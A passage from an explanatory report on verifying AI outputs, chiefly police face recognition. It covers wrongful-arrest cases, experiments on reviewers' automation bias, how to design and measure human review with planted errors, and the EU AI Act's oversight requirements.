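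The Williams case also shows how one search can look like several pieces of evidence. A woman had impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. Yu and Wessler report that a bank investigator sent her picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name.

The bank investigator told police in the first county that face recognition software had identified Williams, without saying who had run it or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the women looked alike. Three police departments now suspected her, all because of one search by an unnamed person.

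Williams lived in Oklahoma, and her social media posts placed her there. The police also had a fraudulent cheque made out to a name they never investigated. She spent six months in jail. A detective in the second or third county could have exposed the weakness of the case by asking how the first county had identified her.

### Robert Dillon and the photograph of a screen

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. In the photos, the man's face was blurred, turned to one side and partly in shadow.

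The ACLU, which represents Robert Dillon, alleges that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search with these photographs or others just as poor. A sergeant there reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was a "93% match on facial features." The 93 percent was a similarity score, not the chance that Dillon was the man. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search returned or how high they scored.

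Two months after the incident, the restaurant's manager picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. She had not followed the man's conversation with the girl, but she knew him as a "regular customer". Her identification and her description of the man as a regular could hardly both be true, because Dillon lived five hours' drive from the restaurant. According to the lawsuit, the investigating officer gave the judge the identification but left out the description.

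The officer had also asked for a search of number-plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles. It found neither vehicle in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. This was weak evidence on its own, because cameras don't cover every road and a culprit could have used another car. If a guilty Dillon had an even chance of escaping the cameras, the result would halve the odds that he was guilty. The officer allegedly left this out of the warrant application too, along with Dillon's denial and his description of a scar from his hairline to his nose.

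The best available check was the restaurant's order record. The man collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through an app or website, which would usually require a payment method, phone number or email address. This record didn't depend on the man's face or the manager's memory, and it could have both cleared Dillon and identified the culprit. Dillon's lawyers believe that the police never asked for it and that nobody looked through older footage, which might have shown the regular customer more clearly.

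Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*.

The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told ABC News that they could not comment (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the search system, denied failing to train officers. It said results are "never 'matches'" and blamed the officer who had treated a result as grounds for arrest.

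The ACLU alleges that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office made a similar mistake in 2026 with Jalil Richardson. A search returned his photograph as an "85% match" in a car theft, and the only further step was a line-up. Richardson had been at work in North Carolina, 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job and his home.

### Angela Lipps and the picture on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service. It returned a picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

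Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures. He explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the photograph on a fake card doesn't have to show the person using it. The search could therefore have correctly identified the person in the photograph and still led police to the wrong woman. Asking a better face examiner to compare the same two pictures wouldn't have helped.

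Federal marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she stayed in custody until 24 December. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* notes that part of her detention in Tennessee was also for unrelated probation violations.

One available check was to compare Lipps with the woman in the surveillance footage. Lipps alleges that they differed in face, build and tattoos. Her bank records provided a more independent check and led to the dismissal of the charges. Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother* reports that they showed deposits of Social Security cheques and purchases near her home when she was allegedly in Fargo. A single purchase shows only where somebody used her card, but a series of deposits and purchases is much harder to explain if she was in Fargo. Her family supplied the records, so the check required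 no special police powers.

West Fargo police had the same search result but decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. This makes it hard to blame the software alone for what happened in Fargo. Lipps is suing the city and its detective for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that they deny breaking the law and say investigators used other methods alongside face recognition. The city acknowledges that it had no written policy on the technology and gave no training in it.

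A case in Jacksonville shows how a correct match can lead to the wrong arrest. Somebody posing as a supermarket assistant manager sent a man's photographs to an undercover officer pretending to be a 13-year-old girl. According to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026), face recognition software identified the man, and deputies arrested him. The match was correct, but he hadn't sent the messages. To find out who had, the police needed to trace the account or device that sent them.

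### Alvi Choudhury and the old custody photograph

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. His solicitor, Gould, explains in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that a search had matched a still from a security camera with a custody photograph taken more than four years before the burglary. The police had the photograph only because they had wrongly arrested Choudhury once before. Gould is suing the police on Choudhury's behalf, so his account gives one side of the dispute.

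Thames Valley Police asked for the arrest and Hampshire Police carried it out. Gould believes the officers who first reviewed the match noticed that both men looked Asian and missed the clear differences between them. The officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. Police held him for nearly 10 hours before releasing him.

Before arresting Choudhury, an officer could have checked the match by taking the still to his home, comparing it with his face, and asking where he had been on the day of the burglary. This also relies on comparing faces, but it would have worked better than looking at the old photograph again because the officer would have seen what he looked like at the time. His phone or work records might have provided evidence that didn't depend on his appearance.

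### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

A check can find an error and still fail to prevent harm. In October 2025, an AI system that looks for guns in camera footage mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun and raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police came to the school, handcuffed the 16-year-old and searched him.

Two reviews had already taken place. Omnilert, the company behind the system, said that its reviewers had verified the image before passing it to the school district, so the first review repeated the software's mistake. The district's security staff then found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal, who did not realise this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support.

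The second review was therefore correct, but the people who acted did not receive its result. If a review catches 90 percent of false alarms and the cancellation arrives in time for 70 percent of those, the review prevents only 63 percent of the needless responses.

A school can reduce this risk by sending the cancellation to everyone who received the alert and marking the alert as cancelled on their screens. Anyone about to call the police should first check whether the alert has been cancelled. If officers are already on their way, the reviewer needs a direct line to whoever is sending them.

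### A procedure for checking

1. Judge whether the input is good enough.
2. List what would be true if the result were wrong.
3. Look for location evidence, records or physical evidence.
4. Look for evidence against the result.
5. Record what the check found.
6. Pass the outcome to whoever will act, and make sure they have received it.

The investigator should first check the picture that the system used for its search. In the Dillon case, an investigator could have asked for the original video instead of a phone photograph of a screen. In the Lipps case, the important question was where the picture had come from. A US forensic standards body, quoted by the ACLU, says face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and that 64 is enough only in ideal conditions. The investigator should also find out how many candidates the search returned and who chose among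 them.

The second step is to imagine that the system has picked the wrong person. If Dillon was not the man in the restaurant, his phone was probably somewhere else, another person had paid for the food, and the man in the footage had no scar. An investigator can check each of these, and the results would differ greatly between a guilty and an innocent man. Checking whether Dillon owned a black jacket like the suspect's would be less useful, because many innocent men own one. Listing the checks before looking at the evidence also makes it harder for the investigator to explain away an awkward result.

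In the third step, the investigator looks for evidence that would still point to this person if they looked nothing like the culprit, such as a payment record or a fingerprint. A line-up doesn't qualify because it relies on the same likeness.

The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), adopted after the Lipps case, gives useful examples of evidence to check, including interviews, phone data, bank records and social media accounts. It also tells officers to submit all the pictures from an incident, which could show that a fake card and the surveillance footage lead to different people. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must review it for further independent evidence. But the policy doesn't define "independent", so a detective could still count a line-up as independent evidence.

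Evidence against the result is sometimes visible straight away. Yu and Wessler report that Trevis Williams, arrested by New York police in 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking. A suspect's denial is weak evidence, because guilty people also deny crimes, but it may include details that police can check, such as Dillon's scar. If the investigator can't explain a serious contradiction, police should delay the arrest.

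A check that finds nothing either way has not confirmed the result. For example, if the bank has no transactions for the day of the crime, the investigator has learned nothing about where the suspect was. The investigator should record that the check was inconclusive, along with any negative findings, such as a plate search with no sightings. Otherwise a supervisor or judge may read only the evidence that supports the match.

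Finally, whoever acts on the result needs to know what the check found. An officer who receives "match confirmed" can't tell whether a colleague glanced at two photographs or traced a payment. The message "Face search result only; bank records not yet checked" makes it clear that an arrest would be premature. When one force asks another to make an arrest, as in the Choudhury case, it should include this information in its request.

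### Scans, transcripts and number plates

The same steps work for medical images, though the independent evidence is different. A doctor first checks that the scan is clear and belongs to the right patient. A second radiologist reading the same scan can't see a tumour that the scan didn't record, but another type of imaging might show it. The doctor who decides on treatment must also read the result.

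A doctor who doubts a dose in a transcript should replay the recording and, if it is unclear, ask the patient. A letter copied from the transcript cannot serve as a check, since it will contain the same wrong dose. If the doctor corrects the transcript, the pharmacy also needs to know.

An officer can catch a misread letter on a number plate by looking at the photograph. This won't reveal that a thief has copied the plate from another car, because the software will have read it correctly. The officer should also compare the car's make and colour with the registration and check whether the report that put the car on the watchlist is still current. If the thief copied the plate from an identical car, evidence of where the registered car was at the time would be more useful.

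A second opinion from a general-purpose AI model is easy to get but may not be independent. If a model mistakes hemlock for cow parsley, it may give the same answer in different words when asked again about the same photograph. A second model may have been trained on many of the same pictures, so its agreement may also add little evidence. A botanist examining the plant itself could check parts that the photograph doesn't show.

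## Keeping human reviewers from agreeing by default

Most checks still begin with a person looking at the system's result. An officer compares two faces on a handset, or a radiologist examines the area that software has marked on a scan. Deployers count on this person to reject the system's mistakes and accept its correct results, but in experiments people do both surprisingly badly.

### Reviewing face matches

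Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 paid volunteers to judge whether each of 12 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person. The researchers excluded 33 who misjudged pictures of celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. The researchers had assigned the labels so that half were wrong.

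| What volunteers were told | Different people judged to be the same | Same person recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because correct labels helped and wrong ones did harm. But an officer who reviews alerts is always in the position of the volunteers in the middle row, because the system has already reported a match. Those volunteers made about 50% more false matches than the ones who were told "different people".

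The labels in that experiment were worthless, so volunteers would have lost nothing by ignoring them. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested what people do with good advice. In five online experiments with 608 people in the UK, participants first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. They then judged another 84, either alone again or with a system's answer on the screen. The table shows the results for five of the groups that had help:

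| System | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Very accurate, with its similarity score shown | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Little better than chance | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

The system improved people's accuracy in every row but the last. But in the first row, participants with help made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs, while the system alone would have made two. They overruled many of its correct answers even though they knew how accurate it was.

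The fourth row is more worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch obvious errors. The researchers had the system give wrong answers only on pairs that at least about nine in ten people had judged correctly without help. They expected participants to correct these errors and so outperform the system. Instead, people became less accurate on those pairs when the system gave the wrong answer.

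The last row is more encouraging, because a bad system did not make people perform worse. This also held in another experiment, where participants knew only that the system would be right on "most" trials. People evidently get some sense of whether a system is good, but they are much worse at telling which of its answers to reject.

Carragher and Hancock's participants were members of the public. In a Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) compared 28 professionals, most of them forensic facial examiners, with 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Each person judged 40 pairs of faces, saw an AI label for each pair, and judged again. Half the labels were wrong. With a correct label, the professionals were right 95.4 percent of the time and the novices 87.5 percent. With a wrong label,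 the figures fell to 71.8 and 68.2 percent, and that gap between the groups could be due to chance.

The professionals rated their trust in the AI much lower than the novices did, but wrong labels still made their judgments worse. The experiment was a harsh test, because its AI was wrong half the time and deserved no trust. Reviewers of an accurate system have better reasons to follow it, and they may find its rare errors even harder to reject.

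Choosing from a candidate list is harder still. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2015 study by White, Dunn and colleagues, in which software searched a large database and returned the eight most similar faces. Participants picked the right person only 44 percent of the time when that person was on the list, and rejected the whole list about 45 percent of the time when the person was absent. Passport officers who used such software every day also made errors in more than half of the trials.

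### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Sánchez describes a similar test with mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 scans for signs of cancer with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8 percent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent, and very experienced ones 45.5 percent. Sánchez cautions that these figures do not apply directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. But starting with ten correct suggestions was realistic, and a police officer may see far more correct alerts than that before the first false one.

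*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that more experienced readers were less swayed by the AI's false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

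The study had only 30 readings per group, too few to show that experts are immune, and Dratsch and colleagues found that they were not. Both experiments suggest that AI suggestions are riskiest when a hospital gives them to its least experienced readers, who may also seem to need them most.

### Does the pair beat the better partner?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was more accurate.

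Good face recognition software is now more accurate than most reviewers, at least on clear photographs, so a reviewer who sees only the pictures the system has already compared will probably lower overall accuracy. Review may still be worthwhile, because overall accuracy gives equal weight to a wrongful arrest and a missed suspect. A reviewer who prevents some wrongful arrests but causes many more missed suspects could be less accurate than the software and still do more good than harm.

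Some evidence also suggests that reviewers are better at rejecting false matches than these experiments imply. Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, had people and two face recognition models judge the same pairs separately, and concluded that people rarely made false matches. The participants did not see the models' answers, so nothing pushed them towards answering "same". Howard and colleagues had also chosen difficult pairs, though the false matches that reach a real reviewer are difficult too.

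### Why people go along with the system

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a suggestion and move too little away from it. A label can lower how alike two faces must look before a reviewer says they belong to the same person. Howard and colleagues found that labels had no clear effect on volunteers' ability to tell faces apart, but the label "same person" made them more willing to report a match. Near the middle of the seven-point scale, this effect was as large as the step from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

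Volunteers did not become worse at telling faces apart. They should have if the main cause was that labels draw attention away from the faces, as an earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested. Less searching is a more plausible explanation when people read medical scans, where a tumour could be anywhere in the image. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites an experiment in which people searched X-rays less when they had both an automated aid and little time.

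Their own experiment shows that people are more likely to defer to a system when they are unsure of their own answer. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and answered again. When the system was right, participants switched to its answer in 30 percent of cases where they had been guessing and 7 percent where they had felt definite. The figures were almost the same when the system was wrong. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that algorithms influenced people more when masks covered part of the faces.

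People and software often struggle with the same faces. Carragher and Hancock found that when the software gave a low score to two photographs of the same person, people also found the pair hard. The link was weaker for photographs of different people. It makes sense for reviewers to defer to a better judge when in doubt, but they may therefore defer most readily in some of the cases where the system is least reliable.

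Hua and colleagues found that participants changed their answers more often when rushed, on 17.7 percent of pairs they had seen for two seconds and 14.8 percent of those they had seen for ten. Rushed participants did not accept significantly more of the system's errors, but the system made only two errors at each speed, too few to tell whether time pressure has that effect.

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things that rarely occur. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people checked pairs of faces for mismatches. Participants missed about 25 percent of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 percent when only one in ten was. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

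False police alerts are much rarer than one in ten. The Metropolitan Police recorded 10 among 2,077 alerts in one year, or about one in 208. An officer who handles two alerts a shift would see a false one about every 104 shifts. Nobody has shown how many errors reviewers miss at that rate, but there is little reason to expect them to do better than when one in ten alerts is false.

Shared responsibility can weaken a check further. When software reports a match, a reviewer confirms it, and an officer makes the stop, each person may assume that someone else has checked the match carefully. The face-matching experiments can't show how strong this effect is, because each participant worked alone. The Kimberlee Williams case shows how it could happen, since police in two counties treated her as a suspect partly because detectives in another county already did.

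### Judging before seeing the answer

Having reviewers decide before they see the system's answer is not enough on its own to prevent anchoring. Participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues gave their own answer first, and seeing the system's answer then raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent. But on the pairs where the system was wrong, they abandoned between 31 and 45 percent of their correct answers, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

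A rough estimate from the published figures is that participants who disagreed with the system switched to its answer about half the time when it was right and about 40 percent of the time when it was wrong. They could not look at the faces again before deciding, which may have made them switch more often. Ng's participants also made their own judgments first, but wrong labels still lowered their accuracy.

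The reviewer's first answer therefore has to affect the final decision. A force could record it, prevent the reviewer from changing it, and treat any disagreement with the system as a reason to get more evidence. It could also combine the two judgments mathematically, giving more weight to the more reliable one. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining independent human and software judgments gave better results than either alone.

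A blind first judgment is hard to arrange when reviewers receive only alerts, because they know the system has matched every pair they see. To hide the system's answer, the deployer has to mix in pairs that it rejected, which creates extra work. In a live operation, the person may also have walked away before the reviewer finishes, so a blind first judgment suits searches after a crime better than stops in the street.

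### Hiding the score

The evidence is mixed on whether to hide the similarity score from reviewers. A score can mislead them, as the "93% match" did in the Robert Dillon case. But in a study by Mueller and colleagues, people who didn't see the score were more likely to miss mismatches. Two groups of Londoners judged the same 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 showed different people. One group saw the system's score and knew the threshold, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally good at telling faces apart, but the second leaned more towards answering "match".

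Participants who saw the scores changed their minds less when a score was close to the threshold. Those who saw only the verdict gained about the same amount of confidence whether the score was clear or borderline. The system made no errors in this experiment, so the results can't show whether scores help people catch errors. Carragher and Hancock found that adding a score did not significantly change accuracy, and Ng found that scores shown beside wrong labels did not improve decisions.

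A reasonable compromise is to hide the verdict and the score until the reviewer has answered, then show the score beside the threshold, never as a percentage. Hiding the result permanently would protect reviewers from the system's errors, but they would also lose its help, which raised accuracy by at least eight percentage points in the tests with the most accurate system.

### A second reader who doesn't know the first verdict

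Telling a second reviewer what the first one decided sways their judgment, just as showing them the system's result does. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels that supposedly came from another person influenced volunteers as much as labels from a computer. This was true even though 18 percent of volunteers in the human-label group said they didn't trust people to identify a face, while 8 percent in the computer-label group said they didn't trust computers to do it.

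The second reviewer should see the pictures without the first reviewer's name, verdict or notes. The average of several people's independent judgments is more accurate than most individuals' judgments, according to research that Carragher and Hancock cite. The gain is smaller when people discuss the faces in pairs. Howard and colleagues describe a study in which pairs did no better than their stronger member, or did worse than they would have if the two people's mistakes were independent.

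A blind second reading requires paying a second reader and having someone settle disagreements. In breast screening, the MASAI trial reduced the extra work by giving only the highest-risk scans to two radiologists. Police could similarly use two readers for matches that would lead to an arrest and one for the rest, though two readers can still mistake the same lookalike for the suspect.

A second algorithm is cheaper and can help decide which cases need a person. Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues found that people corrected errors made by only one model more easily than errors that two models shared. If two models disagree about a pair, a reviewer has a good chance of settling it. If both return a match, another look at the faces is less likely to expose a mistake, so the reviewer's time is better spent on other evidence.

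### Asking for a reason

A form can require reviewers to explain why they accept a result. The face-matching experiments did not test this, and studies of similar measures do not clearly predict whether it would work. Among studies of attempts to improve reliance on AI, such as explanations, Raees and Papangelis counted seven with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect.

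Reviewers' reasons for changing an answer can at least show whether they looked again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists read mammograms, then saw an AI's assessment and explained any changes they made. When they changed a scan's grade, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed as that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Extra confidence that came from this trust added no evidence, but a colleague who read "high confidence" in the report would not know that.

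On a useful form, reviewers would name a feature visible in both pictures, such as a scar or the shape of an ear, and the most important difference between them. "Faces match" should not count as an answer. If this takes one minute per alert, a force with 2,077 alerts a year would need about 35 hours for it. The bigger risk is that reviewers start pasting in the same sentence every time, so a supervisor should compare a sample of answers with the pictures.

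### Time, training and the power to say no

Reviewers with a long queue have less time for each face, but giving them more time helps only a little. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, final accuracy was 77.6 percent for faces that people saw for two seconds and 79.8 percent for those they saw for ten. A deployer that doubled its reviewers' time and changed nothing else would probably see little improvement.

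Shorter candidate lists may be a better use of the same effort. Carragher and Hancock cite a study by Heyer and colleagues in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the list grew. But a short list will sometimes leave out the right person, so the deployer should measure how often the software ranks true matches below the cut-off.

The effect of training is harder to judge because much of the evidence concerns experience. Passport officers in one study were no better on average than untrained people, but individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57 to 95 percent. Forensic facial examiners do reliably better than novices. Mueller and colleagues mention a study in which German passport officers also did better than novices, but did worse the longer they had been in the job. Initial training may explain why they did better than novices, though the study can't prove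 it. A deployer should select reviewers with a face-matching test and retest them, because years of service are a poor guide to ability.

Warning reviewers that the system makes mistakes is cheaper than training them but doesn't work well. Carragher and Hancock found no significant difference between participants who knew the system's exact accuracy and those who did not. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the AI was unreliable. Reviewers would learn more from practicing on the system's actual errors and then seeing the correct answers.

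Reviewers also need the authority to stop an action. At Kenwood High School, security staff correctly cancelled the gun alert, but armed police still came. A police reviewer should be able to block an arrest without a supervisor's approval, and anyone who wants to make the arrest anyway should have to record the new evidence that justifies it.

Formal authority to reject a match may not be enough if using it is risky for the reviewer. Mueller and colleagues note that people adjust their answers according to the rewards and penalties for giving them. If officers face criticism for letting a wanted person go but never hear about their false confirmations, they will tend to confirm. Giving reviewers more power also leads to more wrong rejections, which do less harm if a rejection leads to further checks instead of automatically closing the case.

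### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A deployer can test whether any of these measures work by mixing cases with known answers in with the real ones. Airports do something similar when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. For face recognition, the deployer needs both true and false matches that the software itself made.

Suppose a reviewer receives 50 false matches and 100 true ones over several months, mixed with ordinary work. The reviewer rejects 35 of the false matches and 4 of the true ones.

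Catch rate = 35/50 = 70%

False rejection rate = 4/100 = 4%

With so few cases, the true catch rate could be between about 56 and 81 percent, and the false rejection rate between about 2 and 10 percent. Pooling ten reviewers' results would give the force a much better estimate for the team, but it would hide a reviewer who approves everything.

At these two rates, the same reviewer checking a year of the Metropolitan Police's alerts would catch 7 of the 10 false alerts but also reject about 83 of the 2,067 correct ones. Only 7 of the about 90 rejections would be right, even though the reviewer is much better than chance at telling false alerts from correct ones.

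Many deployers will be tempted to use the override rate, the share of results that reviewers reject, because it needs no planted cases. It reveals very little. If *p* is the share of results that are wrong, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

override rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

When only 0.5 percent of alerts are wrong, the difference between catching every error and catching none changes the override rate by half a percentage point. The table applies the formula to four reviewers who each see the same 2,077 alerts:

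| Reviewer | False alerts caught | Correct alerts rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Rejects 10 alerts at random | probably none | about 10 | 0.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Has the rates measured above | 7 of 10 | 83 | 4.3% |

A perfect reviewer can have the same override rate as one who picks at random. If a police force reports that its officers "rejected only 0.5 percent of alerts", that doesn't show that the system is accurate or that the officers are paying attention. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the system could be bad or the reviewers could be rejecting good results.

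Deployers who use planted cases also need to separate ordinary mistakes from automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of trainee radiologists, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's deliberately wrong suggestion. That count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI. A deployer can avoid this problem by showing half of the planted pairs without the system's verdict. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the pairs shown without the verdict and 60 percent of those shown with it, the verdict accounts for the 20-point difference.

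The results should also be reported separately for each demographic group. People are generally worse at matching faces from ethnic groups they have less experience with, and Carragher and Hancock warn that this could compound the software's biases. If the software produces most of its false matches among Black women, for example, a good average catch rate is not enough if reviewers do badly on those pairs.

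Planted errors may also improve reviewers' performance by making errors less rare. If one in 208 of 2,077 alerts is a false match, a force would have to plant about 220 more to raise the share to one in ten, which would add 11 percent to the work. But people in Papesh and Goldinger's experiment missed nearly half of the mismatches at that rate. Making half of the cases false would take about 2,060 planted false matches and double the work. Reviewers who expect more errors may also reject more correct results, so the force should track how often they do that as well as how often they miss errors.

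The one serious risk of planted cases is that somebody acts on them. The software must reveal that a case was planted as soon as the reviewer answers, before the result can reach an officer in the street. It should also show the reviewer whether the answer was right. Real false alerts are too rare to teach reviewers much, but planted ones can give them practice.

### Can review make a bad system look safe?

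In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for some form of human oversight and argued that such rules can make matters worse. His first objection is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, for reasons like those the experiments above illustrate.

The second objection is that a government can approve a flawed or controversial algorithm it would otherwise have to reject, on condition that a person makes the final decision. Lawmakers assume that this person can catch the algorithm's mistakes, so the rule creates a false sense of security and helps to legitimise the algorithm. When a mistake harms somebody, the agency and the developer can also blame the officer who should have caught it.

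The Home Office answered evidence of bias in its police face recognition software by pointing to human review, which the published tests did not cover. In the Robert Dillon case, the sheriff's office that runs the search system blamed the officer who relied on the result. The officer may well have been at fault, but a system that depends on nobody making that mistake needs evidence that people rarely make it.

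Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and decide whether to approve it.

One argument for keeping human review is that nearly all the experiments asked people to compare the same images as the system, with no other evidence. An officer can use other evidence, such as the bank records that cleared Angela Lipps, and reading those records requires no skill at recognizing faces. Without a reviewer, nobody would notice such evidence before an arrest.

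Green's argument is therefore strongest against review that nobody has tested and that relies on a second look at the same pictures. It is much weaker against a police force that publishes how often its reviewers catch errors and forbids arrests without independent evidence, because that force has supplied much of the proof he asks for. Even good review can't settle whether police should scan crowds at all, which is a decision for the public process he proposes.

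If reviewers catch only a few planted errors, say two in ten, even after retraining, the deployer should stop citing human review as a safeguard. It should assume that most false matches will get past the reviewer when it chooses its threshold and decides whether to use the system at all.

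## What laws, courts and police policies require

Laws and police policies often call for "human review" or "verification" of a match without explaining what the reviewer must do. Such a rule can mean any of three things:

| Requirement | What happens | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| A person looks at the result | An officer compares the two pictures | Lookalikes who would deceive most people |
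| Two people look at the result | Two reviewers separately compare the same two pictures | Lookalikes who deceive both of them |
| Independent evidence supports the result | Somebody finds a payment, fingerprint or work record that bears on whether it is right | Cases where that evidence is also wrong |

EU law requires two people to confirm certain matches before anyone acts on them. British police rely mainly on an officer's judgment, and some American police forces forbid arrests based on a match without independent evidence.

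### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by their faces or other physical features without their active involvement. The category covers both live cameras and later searches with a still from a security camera, but not identity verification, such as on a phone or at an airport gate.

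The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is in a product that already needs outside safety approval. This covers much of the software that reads medical scans. The Act does not list number-plate readers, gun detectors or ordinary transcription programs as high-risk categories, but a particular use could make one of them high-risk.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has delayed the duties for remote identification from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A new police face search system will therefore have to comply eight months before new cancer-detection software. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without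 such a change.

### From the developer's instructions to the operator

Under Article 15, the developer must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, they must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

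This covers much of what an operator needs to know, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify the metrics. A developer could argue that it had complied by declaring that its software finds 99 percent of the people in a gallery, without saying how often it returns a match for people who are not in the gallery. Technical standards may close that gap, but the deployer would still have to work out the precision of its own alerts.

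Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse those results, and stay aware of automation bias. People can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. In experiments, warning people about a system's mistakes made little difference to how they used its answers. A deployer could cover automation bias only briefly in training, and the article does not require it to test whether its reviewers catch errors.

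Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

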